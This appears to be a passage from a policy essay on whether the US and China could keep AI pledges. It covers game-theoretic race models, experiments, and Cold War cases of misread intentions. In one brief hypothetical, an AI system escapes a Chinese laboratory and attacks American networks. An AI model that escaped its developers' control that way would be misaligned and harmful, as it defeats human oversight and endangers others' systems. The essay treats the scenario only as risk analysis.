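Both boundaries rise with L, so the state that is behind needs a greater fear of catastrophe before it will pause. This produces four possible "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, both pause or both race, depending on what each expects. In Subversion, the Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races to overtake it. In Safe Harmony, both pause. With W and σ as before, these are the values of C that lead to each:

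| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both pause | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | None | Above 4.3 |
| 95% | None | None | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

The Trust world shrinks as the Frontrunner's lead grows, and it disappears once the Frontrunner's chance of winning passes about 79 per cent. A leader that far ahead can be careful and still probably win. If the state behind is careful too, it will probably lose, so it gambles unless it thinks a catastrophe would be several times as bad as victory would be good. If the American lead were that large, Washington might be right to see Beijing as an exploiter type, even if both feared catastrophe.

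A smaller prize for winning makes restraint easier. For evenly matched states, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 moves the start of the Trust world from 1.6 down to 0.8. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes the related point that losing a race is much less frightening if AI does not give the winner a decisive advantage. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the start of the Trust world about as much as the smaller prize does, because neither state can be confident of winning a race.

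The model's weakest assumption is probably that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster. Roussel and colleagues take this figure from surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. But these surveys concern advanced AI in general, while the figure in the model should be only the risk added by racing. The model also treats the risk after a pause as zero. If racing gave the same boost in speed at only a 5 per cent risk, C would have to reach 6.8 instead of 1.6 before evenly matched states would consider pausing.

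Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments have come to see losing control as more damaging since 2023, which would move the world towards a stable pause. They point to open letters from researchers, opinion polls, Biden's executive order on AI safety and the creation of national AI safety institutes. (Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised some of those letters and has called for a ban on superintelligence.) This evidence suggests that more people are worried, but it does not show how any government weighs catastrophe against victory, and little of it concerns Beijing.

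### Why RAND's models look more pessimistic

Two papers from RAND, an American research organisation, seem to suggest otherwise. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Exactly one of them will build AGI. The first to do so gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers the harm from misuse, loss of control and war.

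A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) before subtracting the cost, c. If this gain is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the same order of payoffs as an assurance game. Suppose that A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.2, so the gain from speed is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. When c is 1, the payoffs are T = 7.8, R = 7, P = 6 and S = 4.2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 3, they are R = 7, T = 5.8, P = 4 and S = 2.2, so it is an assurance game. The trust threshold in this model is the gain from speed divided by c. When c is 3, that is 1.8/3, or 0.6.

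So the paper's title describes only half of its result, and its central condition is much like the one that Roussel and colleagues found. The models differ in what a state achieves by holding back alone. In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries suffer the full harm, c, as soon as either accelerates, even if the careful one wins. Restraint by one country therefore makes neither safer, and however large c is, each will accelerate if it is sure that the other will. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the risk depends on which state wins. A state that pauses while an equal rival races still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, so pausing cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent. This small reduction is enough to make pausing worthwhile if C is above 8.9.

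*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion, that even the risk of extinction will not stop a race. If a state faces the same danger whether it races or waits, the danger does not affect its choice, and only the benefit of winning does. This reasoning holds for a state that expects its rival to go ahead regardless, but not for one whose rival would keep a pledge, because racing would then create a danger that did not exist before. Since the argument assumes that the state already distrusts its rival, it cannot show that the distrust is justified.

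Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the fastest economic growth, but each country does best by sabotaging the other, so both do. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated rounds and the chance of a preemptive strike, each of which worsens the rivalry. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation. The mutual sabotage therefore depends on leaving shared disasters out of the payoffs. Sabotage also differs from racing, and a country might be willing to give up one but not the other.

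The two RAND papers differ about repetition. It can help sustain restraint in the version of the game that Abraham and colleagues model over many rounds. In each round AGI may or may not arrive, and if it does not, both countries earn something from ordinary AI progress. Suppose that c is 1, which makes the one-shot game a prisoner's dilemma in which cheating gains a country 0.8. If each country must choose one pace for the whole game and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any round, mutual restraint is stable as long as it earns each country 0.09 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, restraint has to earn 0.8 more. Abraham and colleagues keep this chance fixed, but if it rose over time, a pledge that both sides were happy to keep at first could turn into a prisoner's dilemma as AGI came near.

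Deadlock cannot occur in the one-shot models of either Roussel or Abraham and their colleagues. In these models, a mutual race improves neither side's odds and increases the risk to both, so it is always worse than mutual restraint. But the political scientist Sarah Kreps contributed a paper on how accelerating AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. A government that believed this might prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause.

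### How people behave in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play such a race for money. They recruited 471 people online, put them in pairs, and asked each to act as a company developing a technology. After exclusions and dropouts, they analysed 338 players. In every round each player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

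Unsafe choices carried a delayed risk. A winner who had chosen Unsafe every time had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything earned in the race, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had chosen it half the time had half that chance, and the loser faced no such risk.

Players also earned points in each round:

| Points for the player choosing | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
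|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

This is a deadlock, because T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. A player loses a point by playing Safe, and playing Unsafe does no damage within the round, so both players earn more when both play Unsafe (P) than when both play Safe (R).

The prize and the delayed risk change the game over the whole race. Two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe would expect 68 each before accounting for the chance of a setback. If those were the only two strategies, the race would be a deadlock in the 10 per cent version and an assurance game in the other two. The trust threshold would be 0.68 in the 60 per cent version and only 0.03 in the 90 per cent one.

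But players could also cheat a little. In a nine-round race against someone who always played Safe, a player who chose Unsafe once would finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. Even in the 90 per cent version, that player would face only a 10 per cent risk of a setback and could expect 99 points instead of 59. Two governments could face the same problem with an AI pledge. Each might prefer mutual restraint to an all-out secret race and still be tempted by a training run slightly over the limit.

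The players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent version and 56 per cent of the time in both the 60 and 90 per cent versions. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no significant difference. The risk players accepted in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices either.

The rival's last move mattered most. After a rival had played Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were about 2.4 times as high. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this result was barely statistically significant and lost significance when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, each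 step behind was estimated to lower those odds instead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed. Their experiment also put all the risk on the winner, so it can't show how people would react to a catastrophe that hit both sides.

### Different pledges, different games

The same two governments can face a prisoner's dilemma over one pledge and an assurance game over another. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Building them can be a prisoner's dilemma, because a state with the only arsenal can take what it wants from the other. Using them against a rival that can hit back is closer to an assurance game. The essay gives payoffs of 0 if neither side strikes, −2 for striking alone, −4 if both strike and −5 for being the only one struck, which makes the trust threshold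 one third.

No one has measured the payoffs of the AI pledges that Washington and Beijing have discussed or might discuss, but their likely structure differs a good deal:

| Pledge | What a lone cheater gains | What a lone complier loses | Likely game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Usually little | Usually little | Harmony, or an assurance game with a low threshold |
| Notification of AI incidents | Secrecy about failures and abilities | Some secrets and some pride | Assurance game for most accidents, prisoner's dilemma for revealing ones |
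| Limits on training | A commercial and military lead | Possibly a great deal | Prisoner's dilemma without inspections |
| Halt to superintelligence | A chance of dominance and a risk of catastrophe | Possibly its independence | Depends on beliefs about risk |

A government that lets a machine launch nuclear weapons endangers itself first, so it has a reason to keep humans in charge of launches whatever its rival does. The exception would be a government that feared a surprise attack on its leaders and wanted to guarantee retaliation.

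Incident notification is harder to classify. If an AI system escapes a Chinese laboratory and starts attacking American networks, Beijing has good reason to explain at once, even if it doubts that Washington would do the same. But if the incident would reveal an unknown military program, Beijing might prefer to keep quiet and hope nobody traces it. Whether the pledge is an assurance game could depend on which incidents it covers, and the two governments have not made that clear.

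Limits on training cover systems that are valuable and mostly not catastrophic, so states would be strongly tempted to cheat, and cheating once would carry little danger. Inspections could change the payoffs, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that states would accept them for AI in general. Drawing on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, they argue that arms control fails when inspections thorough enough to confirm compliance also reveal enough to threaten the inspected state's security. This problem would be severe for AI because military and civilian uses rely on much the same systems. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about a pledge that covers only superintelligence, because a project that large would stand out from civilian work and inspectors could check it without seeing much else.

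Governments would also have to restrain companies whose payoffs differ from their own. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when the market is large enough, firms race to AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. A flexible limit might work better than a fixed one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines two firms that can change speed at any time. In one equilibrium, the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond what is known to be safe and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up, while the firm behind keeps racing. When the two are level, both pause unless they are already too far beyond the safe point. But a flat-out race is also an equilibrium, even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

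A halt to superintelligence can mean two things, and the difference matters. In the pause that Roussel and colleagues describe, each side still has a chance of building ASI safely later. In the LessWrong essay's model, nobody builds it at all, and each side gets nothing. A state that cheats on such a ban gets the prize unless its system causes a catastrophe. Cheating is worse than complying if the probability of catastrophe is greater than

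W / (W + D)

where W is now the value of winning and D is how bad the catastrophe would be. At a 15 per cent risk, D has to be 5.7 times W before a permanent ban becomes an assurance game. Roussel and colleagues' pause needs a catastrophe only 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, if the states are evenly matched. A government might therefore accept a pause but cheat on a ban.

The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race, so fear of Chinese dominance cannot by itself turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. It does raise the trust threshold. If winning is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −9, and the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, the threshold is 0.44 when losing is worth −1 and 0.71 when losing is worth −5. The essay also finds that if losing is less bad than winning is good, a very low risk of catastrophe produces deadlock.

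### Guessing what the other side believes

The risk in these formulas is the risk as each government sees it, so a government's type can change while its interests stay the same. Suppose Washington and Beijing both think a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good. The formula then puts the dividing line at a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If Beijing thinks the chance is 20 per cent, it is an assurance type and will keep a ban that it trusts Washington to keep. If it thinks the chance is 5 per cent, it is an exploiter type and will cheat.

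Washington could therefore understand what China's leaders want and still misjudge what they would do. American officials who think ASI is very dangerous might wrongly assume Beijing agrees, and trust a government that sees little to fear. Others might take Beijing's investment in AI as proof that it isn't worried, even if its leaders are frightened and racing only because they expect the Americans to race. Chinese officials could make both mistakes about Washington. The formal models offer little help here, since Abraham and colleagues assume both countries see the same risks and benefits, while Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from a catastrophe as an objective fact and leave differences in belief to future work.

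Beliefs about risk can also change much faster than interests. An accident or an alarming test result could turn an exploiter type into an assurance type within weeks, and a run of successful safety research could do the reverse. If only one government saw the evidence, the other would have no reason to revise its estimate of what its rival would do.

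## Have rivals misread each other's preferences before, and why?

The most direct way to find out whether two rivals misread each other is to ask both. Each side ranks the four outcomes and then guesses how the other would rank them. If a guess differs from the other side's answer, either the guess is wrong or the answer is dishonest.

Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, came closest to running this test during the Cold War. Plous surveyed the United States Senate, used stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, and also reviewed public statements by American and Soviet politicians. Plous concluded that the nuclear arms race looked more like a perceptual dilemma than the prisoner's dilemma earlier game theorists had described. Both sides most wanted mutual disarmament, but each thought the other most wanted to be the only one with weapons.

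The table illustrates the idea, with 4 for the outcome a superpower likes best and 1 for the one it likes least.

| Outcome for one superpower | Its own ranking | The ranking its rival attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Both disarm (R) | 4 | 3 |
| It alone stays armed (T) | 3 | 4 |
| Both stay armed (P) | 2 | 2 |
| It alone disarms (S) | 1 | 1 |

The first set of numbers forms an assurance game and the second forms a prisoner's dilemma, so each superpower arms because it believes the other will arm regardless.

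Believing that a rival wants one-sided advantage is not quite enough to cause this, because the rival might be one of Stein's opportunists, which back down before a firm opponent. Opportunists rank the outcomes T > R > S > P, as in the game of chicken. A survey that asked only for each side's favourite outcome could not distinguish an opportunist from a rival that would arm whatever the other side did.

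The senators' answers about their own preferences are hard to trust. It is embarrassing for a senator to tell a psychologist that the United States should keep its weapons while the Soviet Union gives them up, but not to say that the Soviets want that advantage for themselves. So a survey like this could find a gap between what each side says it wants and what the other side thinks it wants, even if both secretly wanted the advantage. A senator who imagined perfect inspections could also sincerely rank mutual disarmament first and still vote for new missiles.

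The evidence on Soviet preferences is weaker still. Stand-ins can't report what the Politburo wanted, and public declarations have the same problem as the senators' answers. The Soviet government, for example, publicly supported a ban on biological weapons, signed it in 1972 and secretly broke it. The survey is therefore better evidence of what American politicians believed about Moscow than of whether those beliefs were wrong.

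Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, criticised writers who explained the Cold War as a spiral of mutual fear. Jervis thought they had assumed, with little or no evidence, that the Soviet Union was content with the status quo. In his view, their disagreement with supporters of deterrence came down to different readings of Soviet intentions. Plous tried to supply the missing evidence, but could not get it from the people who ran the Soviet Union.

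In a later study, published in 1990, researchers asked Australian federal parliamentarians and members of a chamber of commerce, the army and peace groups how they saw the two superpowers. The respondents saw a prisoner's dilemma more often than a perceptual dilemma, although the groups differed, and many thought both superpowers were aggressive. Australians had less reason than American senators to flatter the United States, so their answers are some reason to doubt the senators' account of themselves. But the Australians were also guessing, and if people tend to exaggerate the hostility of foreign governments, they could have been wrong about both superpowers.

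Plous later tested in the laboratory how a player might escape a perceptual dilemma (Plous (1987), under the same main title). Historians can sometimes learn from archives what a rival was doing and why, which helps them judge whether real governments have been caught in such a dilemma.

### The German atomic bomb

Americans at first had good reasons to fear a German atomic bomb. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Germany had some of the world's best physicists and a strong chemical industry, and it gained uranium mines when it took over Czech territory. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling Czech uranium. The German army started a uranium project that September.

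Early in 1942 the German army's weapons office concluded that an atomic bomb would not come in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of Germany's nuclear project. In June the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and Speer decided against an industrial effort to make a bomb. German physicists continued small experiments towards a reactor. That same summer the United States set up the Manhattan Project, which eventually employed more than 100,000 people. The project's leaders feared that Germany had started first and might still be ahead.

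Little of the evidence they received could have proved them wrong. Germany was expanding heavy water production at a plant in occupied Norway. Some reactors that can make material for bombs use heavy water, but physicists also use it in reactor research that doesn't lead to a bomb. German secrecy was equally consistent with a huge programme and a tiny one. By early 1944 British intelligence thought that Germany had no large programme, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted firmer proof.

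The Alsos mission, a team of American soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies through Europe from the end of 1943 to look for the German bomb project. Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who knew many of the German scientists personally, led its scientific work. In November 1944 the team reached Strasbourg and found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of the project's leading physicists. Goudsmit concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. In April 1945 the team found the last German reactor experiment in a cave at Haigerloch, in south-west Germany. The reactor had never sustained a chain reaction, which the Americans had achieved in Chicago in December 1942.

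The Americans had misjudged Germany's actions and, to some extent, its capabilities, but not its preferences. They feared that Germany was making an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb, and it was not. Hitler's government dropped the idea because it expected the war to end first, and nothing suggests that it would have kept a promise not to build one. Heisenberg later hinted that German physicists had been glad of the chance to avoid making a bomb. Many historians doubt this, but even if it were true, their reluctance would not have made the government an assurance type.

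The case provides more evidence about American preferences. Fear of Germany was the main reason for starting the Manhattan Project, but the project did not slow down when that fear went away. Goudsmit later recalled telling an army officer that the United States would not need to use its bomb now that Germany had none. The officer replied that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos after learning that the Germans had given up, but his colleagues stayed. Anyone who thought Washington wanted the bomb only as insurance against Hitler would have underestimated what it would gain from being the only country with one. Washington's payoffs may also have changed during the project, since it was still at war with Japan and had already spent a great deal.

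### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies estimated in August 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, made the "missile gap" a theme of the 1960 presidential campaign.

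President Dwight Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed. U-2 spy planes had found no missile bases beyond the test range, but they had covered only part of the country, and Eisenhower could not publish the photographs without admitting to the flights. The flights over the Soviet Union ended in May 1960, when Soviet air defences shot down a U-2. That August, a Corona satellite returned the first usable film from space. By September 1961, with many more satellite pictures, US intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers able to fire at the United States. The real number was probably at the bottom of that range or below it. The United States by then had several dozen ICBMs, missile submarines and a much larger bomber force, so the gap was in its favour.

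The analysts were probably not far wrong about Soviet capabilities, since Soviet industry might have produced hundreds of missiles if Moscow had put everything else aside. They were badly wrong about Soviet actions because they had no count of the missiles built and relied on a mistaken assumption about preferences, that Moscow wanted as many missiles as possible as soon as possible. The first Soviet ICBM was enormous, took hours to prepare and needed a huge exposed launch site, so Khrushchev deployed only a handful and waited for a better model. He bluffed in the meantime, which shows that a state can help cause its rival's mistake. A government that exaggerates its AI programme for prestige takes the same risk.

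The analysts made a narrow mistake about preferences by overestimating how much Moscow valued a quick lead with a poor missile. It does not follow that Moscow would have kept an agreement to limit missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev tried to make up for the Soviet shortage by sending shorter-range missiles to Cuba, and around 1970 the Soviet Union overtook the United States in number of ICBMs. An exploiter type would have done both, but a frightened assurance type might have too, because the Kennedy administration had meanwhile decided to build about a thousand Minuteman missiles. *A perilous sense of security* puts much of the responsibility on Washington, and argues that American fears, combined with technical and economic strength, made the country a leading force in the arms race.

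### Clearer mistakes about preferences

Less famous cases come closer to the error that would ruin an AI pledge. After Prussia defeated France in 1871, the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, mainly wanted to protect what Germany had won. Yet according to Jervis, most European statesmen thought for at least ten years that Bismarck was planning further aggression. The evidence was ambiguous because his manoeuvres to keep the peace looked much like the earlier ones that had prepared for war, and the statesmen interpreted the new behaviour in light of the old. This was a true misjudgment of preferences, since Europe mistook a satisfied power for an expansionist one.

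A government can also misjudge how much its rival would mind a punishment. During fighting in Cuba early in the twentieth century, President Theodore Roosevelt threatened to send in troops if anyone raided American property. Both Cuban factions thought an American intervention would help them, so both began attacking American property, as Jervis recounts in *Deterrence and Perception*. In the 1960s, American officials thought the threat of a long and destructive war would make North Vietnam give up reunifying the country. They worked hard to make the threat believable and overlooked the possibility that Hanoi would believe it and fight anyway.

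Inspections and penalties could fail for the same reason. Suppose Washington tries to turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game with a penalty that it thinks would lower Beijing's payoff by 4. The penalty would really lower it by only 1, perhaps because it consists of chip restrictions that Beijing already expects. With the payoffs in the first prisoner's dilemma above and a 50 per cent chance of being caught, Beijing's expected payoff from cheating alone would fall from 4 to 3.5. That is still more than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so Beijing would cheat, contrary to what Washington expected.

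Jervis thought that such mistakes about what a rival values were probably a less important cause of failed deterrence than mistakes about whether a threat was credible. But deterrence depends on making a rival afraid, while an AI pledge depends on trusting it. Governments in these cases also misread preferences in both directions, since the Americans underestimated North Vietnam's determination. None of the cases is a clear example of two assurance types losing an agreement because each mistook the other for an exploiter. It is much easier to show from the archives that a government's fear was exaggerated than to show what its rival would have done under an agreement that nobody made.

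### Seeing too much hostility and too much planning

The case studies are more useful for explaining how such mistakes happen. Some explanations concern how people judge one another, and psychologists have tested several of these in experiments. Others concern how governments work, and the evidence for them comes mostly from history and interviews.

Jervis proposed in 1968 that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. It seemed to him that leaders had wrongly expected an attack on their interests more often than an aggressor had lulled them into a false sense of security. He did not count the cases, and a count would be difficult because some mistakes leave no trace, as when a state trusts a cheat and never finds out, or when two friendly governments never try to make an agreement because each is suspicious of the other. There are also famous cases of leaders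 underestimating hostility, such as Britain's view of Hitler in the 1930s.

Jervis also proposed that governments see their rivals as more centralised and disciplined than they are. Officials see the muddle and bargaining behind their own government's policies but only the finished policies of another, so they look for a plan that would explain them. In the late 1880s, while Germany and the United States were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa, their agents on the islands were provoking each other. Each government assumed that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. He also cites work outside diplomacy, on labour disputes, in which unions and managers each tend to think that a headquarters controls the other, and on the US House of Representatives, where members of each party tended to see the other party as more united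 than their own.

The same tendency would make it easier to mistake a firm's breach of an AI pledge for cheating by the state. American officials who overestimated Beijing's control over its developers would then think Beijing less likely to be an assurance type, even though the breach might only show that Beijing was bad at enforcement.

*The Damocles Delusion* finds that people feel more threatened by other countries when they see their own as powerful. In a survey of elites, a sense of Russian power predicted how threatened they felt more consistently than the competing explanations did. In an experiment in the United States, people perceived more threat when they thought about their country's power rising than when they thought about it declining. In the State Department's published Cold War records, a greater sense of American power went along with a greater sense of threat from the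 Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. This archival result is a correlation, and a crisis could make officials write more about both American strength and foreign threats. But the three methods together support the finding better than any one would alone, and it fits the missile gap, when the United States panicked even though it was the stronger superpower.

### Explaining a rival by its character

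People often explain a stranger's behaviour by the stranger's character and overlook the circumstances. Psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error. In the best-known experiment, published by Edward Jones and Victor Harris in 1967, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even when they knew that the side had been assigned, they tended to think that the writers of pro-Castro essays liked Castro more than the writers of anti-Castro essays did. An official who discounts the fear that drives a rival's build-up makes a similar mistake.

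The evidence is much weaker for the companion claim, that people explain their own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by character. The psychologist Bertram Malle combined 173 studies in 2006 and found almost no such difference on average. The difference did appear for bad behaviour, and it tended to reverse for good behaviour.

Jervis had suggested something similar about states. When a rival does what a government wants, the government tends to credit its own influence, but when the rival does something unwelcome, it tends to blame the rival's motives. American representatives in Russia after the revolution protested to the Bolsheviks about several of their actions, and when the Bolsheviks changed course, the representatives thought their protests were the reason. A government that reasoned this way about an AI pledge would attribute its rival's compliance to its own firmness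 and every breach to the rival's bad faith, so its trust in the rival could fall but would hardly ever rise.

Experiments also show people applying a double standard to rival countries. Stuart Oskamp reported in 1965 that American students judged similar actions more favourably when the United States took them than when the Soviet Union did. Such a double standard may be justified, and the experiments can't show whether it is. Jervis points out that a person who already has good reason to think a state is aggressive is being logical, not emotional, when he distrusts its moves.

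### Failing to see how one's own acts look

Governments that mean no harm tend to assume that everyone knows it. Jervis found it strange that leaders rarely tried to see their own actions as an adversary would, since their policies depended on it, and he thought every government should have an office for working out how its rivals saw the world. Wanting to think well of oneself makes this harder. Before the First World War, Thomas Sanderson, a retired head of the British Foreign Office, suggested that the Empire must look to foreigners like "some huge giant sprawling all over the globe", with gouty fingers and toes that nobody could approach without setting off a scream. Few other British officials could believe that anyone saw them that way.

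An early limit on bombing in the Second World War broke down partly for this reason. In the first eighteen months of the war, Germany and, to a lesser extent, Britain wanted to restrict the targets their air forces attacked. Each side knew what limits it was trying to observe and why it had made apparent exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam. Each wrongly assumed the other side understood this too. Both also bombed less accurately than they believed, so they underestimated the damage the other side saw. The historian George Quester reconstructed the episode, and Jervis used it to show how a message can fail even when the sender is sincere.

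An unwritten AI limit could fail in the same way. A government might keep its large training runs within the limit but make an exception for a medical project. If it didn't think to explain the exception to its rival, the rival would see only a run that exceeded the limit.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon use the term "transparency bias" for the assumption that one's intentions are obvious. In a passage quoted in *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases*, they argue that this bias leads well-meaning governments to underestimate how much reassurance the other side needs. The other side then sees more hostility than exists and responds with hostility of its own. If both governments have the bias, each will be puzzled by a reaction that its own failure to offer reassurance helped cause.

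### Experiments on hawkish bias

Kahneman and Renshon (2009) argued in *Hawkish Biases* that most of the biases psychologists have found push decisions about conflict towards suspicion, hostility and aggression and away from trust and compromise. A common reply is that governments decide in committees, where colleagues can correct one another's biases.

Kertzer and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested this reply in three large experiments on groups. They looked at three biases, which Kertzer explained in Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn't just one man making call?* (2022):

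- People take more risks when they are losing or afraid of losing, like gamblers who double down.
- The more an act hurts them, the more likely people are to think that someone did it on purpose.
- People think less of a proposal when the other side makes it, even if they would have liked it from their own side. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation.

Groups were just as biased as individuals. Having a leader rather than deciding as equals made no significant difference. Groups with more diverse members showed similar bias and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Kertzer added that groups might sometimes do worse than individuals when facing losses.

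Only the second and third biases involve beliefs about the rival. A willingness to take risks to avoid a loss affects how a government values its own options, so it could lead a state that has fallen behind in AI to race even if it understood its rival perfectly. The belief that harm is deliberate would lead a government to mistake an accident for an attack, or a firm's breach for a state's. Reactive devaluation would make a rival's offer of inspections look like a trick.

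In an experiment that illustrates reactive devaluation, Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when the experimenters told them that Palestinians had written it. This reaction can be partly reasonable, because the author of a proposal presumably expects to benefit from it. But some participants were rejecting terms that their own government had put forward.

Groups may also be slower than individuals to change their minds. In another group experiment, *Diplomacy by Committee*, Kertzer, Carly Wayne and two other political scientists found that groups initially rated a rival's resolve higher than individuals did and revised that estimate less in response to new evidence. Resolve is a willingness to accept losses to get one's way, so a state can be resolute without wanting to cheat. But if cabinets behave like these groups, an early judgement about Beijing or Washington will be hard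 to change.

All these experiments tested people's judgment in settings that researchers designed. The participants in the 2022 experiments met online and were not making decisions for a country. Officials have more information, more experience and far more at stake, which could weaken or strengthen the biases. Still, the experiments are evidence against the claim that discussion alone will remove the problem.

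Research on political elites provides some evidence that experience does not prevent such misjudgments. It examines their beliefs about the public, whose preferences researchers can measure by survey, because a rival government's true preferences are hard to measure. Kertzer and co-authors found that elites think the public is more isolationist than it is and underestimate how far support from international organisations would sway it. The elites with the strongest stereotype of an isolationist public made the largest error. Stereotyping explained the mistake better than elites assuming that the public shared their own views. Elites who can misjudge the wishes of people they live among and depend on for votes can also misjudge those of a secretive rival.

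### Planning for the worst

Robert McNamara, who oversaw the Minuteman programme as defence secretary, described another cause in a 1967 speech in San Francisco. In 1961 the Soviet Union had few ICBMs but could have built many more. McNamara had no evidence that it planned to, but thought a planner had to prepare for the worst plausible case, not just the most likely one. He said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. McNamara was defending his own record, though few people were better placed to know why the arsenal grew so large.

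Such caution can make sense. Jervis warned that leaders who overestimate hostility would not necessarily do better by correcting for it, because wrongly trusting an enemy may do far more harm than a needless arms race. The trust threshold already reflects this, because it rises with the harm from being cheated.

An analyst and a policymaker can count the same danger twice if the analyst lowers the probability that a rival will cooperate and the policymaker also builds caution into the payoffs. Neither may know what the other has done. Suppose Washington does better by keeping the pledge to share test methods only if the chance that Beijing will keep it is above 0.5, and the evidence supports a chance of 0.7. If the analyst reports 0.45 to be safe, Washington will break the pledge. At 0.7, Washington's expected payoff would have been 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1 from keeping the pledge and 0.7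 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 from breaking it.

Worst-case reasoning can also become impossible to disprove if analysts treat both the presence and the absence of evidence as signs of a threat. In 1976 the CIA's director allowed a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, to write a competing estimate of Soviet strategic aims. The panel complained that the CIA had counted Soviet weapons and neglected Soviet goals, and it concluded that Moscow was seeking superiority. It found no evidence that the Soviet navy had deployed a way of tracking submarines without sound, but suggested that the navy might have deployed one anyway. By Bayes' rule, if finding such a system would have made a threatening interpretation more likely, not finding one must make that interpretation less likely, even if only slightly.

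Similar reasoning about AI would treat a failure to find a secret Chinese training run as proof that China had hidden it well. Some states do conceal things, and the Soviet Union was hiding its biological weapons programme while Team B was writing. How strongly a failed search suggests that nothing is there depends on how likely the search was to find something that was, and an analyst ought to estimate that likelihood before looking.

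### Who gains from a threatening rival

Some people benefit when their country's rival looks dangerous. Disagreements inside American intelligence over the missile gap are the clearest example. In June 1961 the agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union had between 50 and 100 ICBM launchers. Air Force intelligence thought it had about 120, while the Army and Navy thought it had only a few. They all had access to much the same evidence, but the Air Force ran the American ICBM programme and wanted it to grow, while the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money.

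The pattern is consistent with interests shaping the estimates, but it doesn't prove that anybody was dishonest. The Army and Navy had an interest in a low figure, and theirs turned out to be right. The CIA had interests too. Its former director Allen Dulles had claimed that an agency with no policies or weapons of its own could avoid bending the facts. Jervis replied that the CIA had come to see the world in a way that made espionage and subversion important, and would have lost its special place in government if they stopped mattering.

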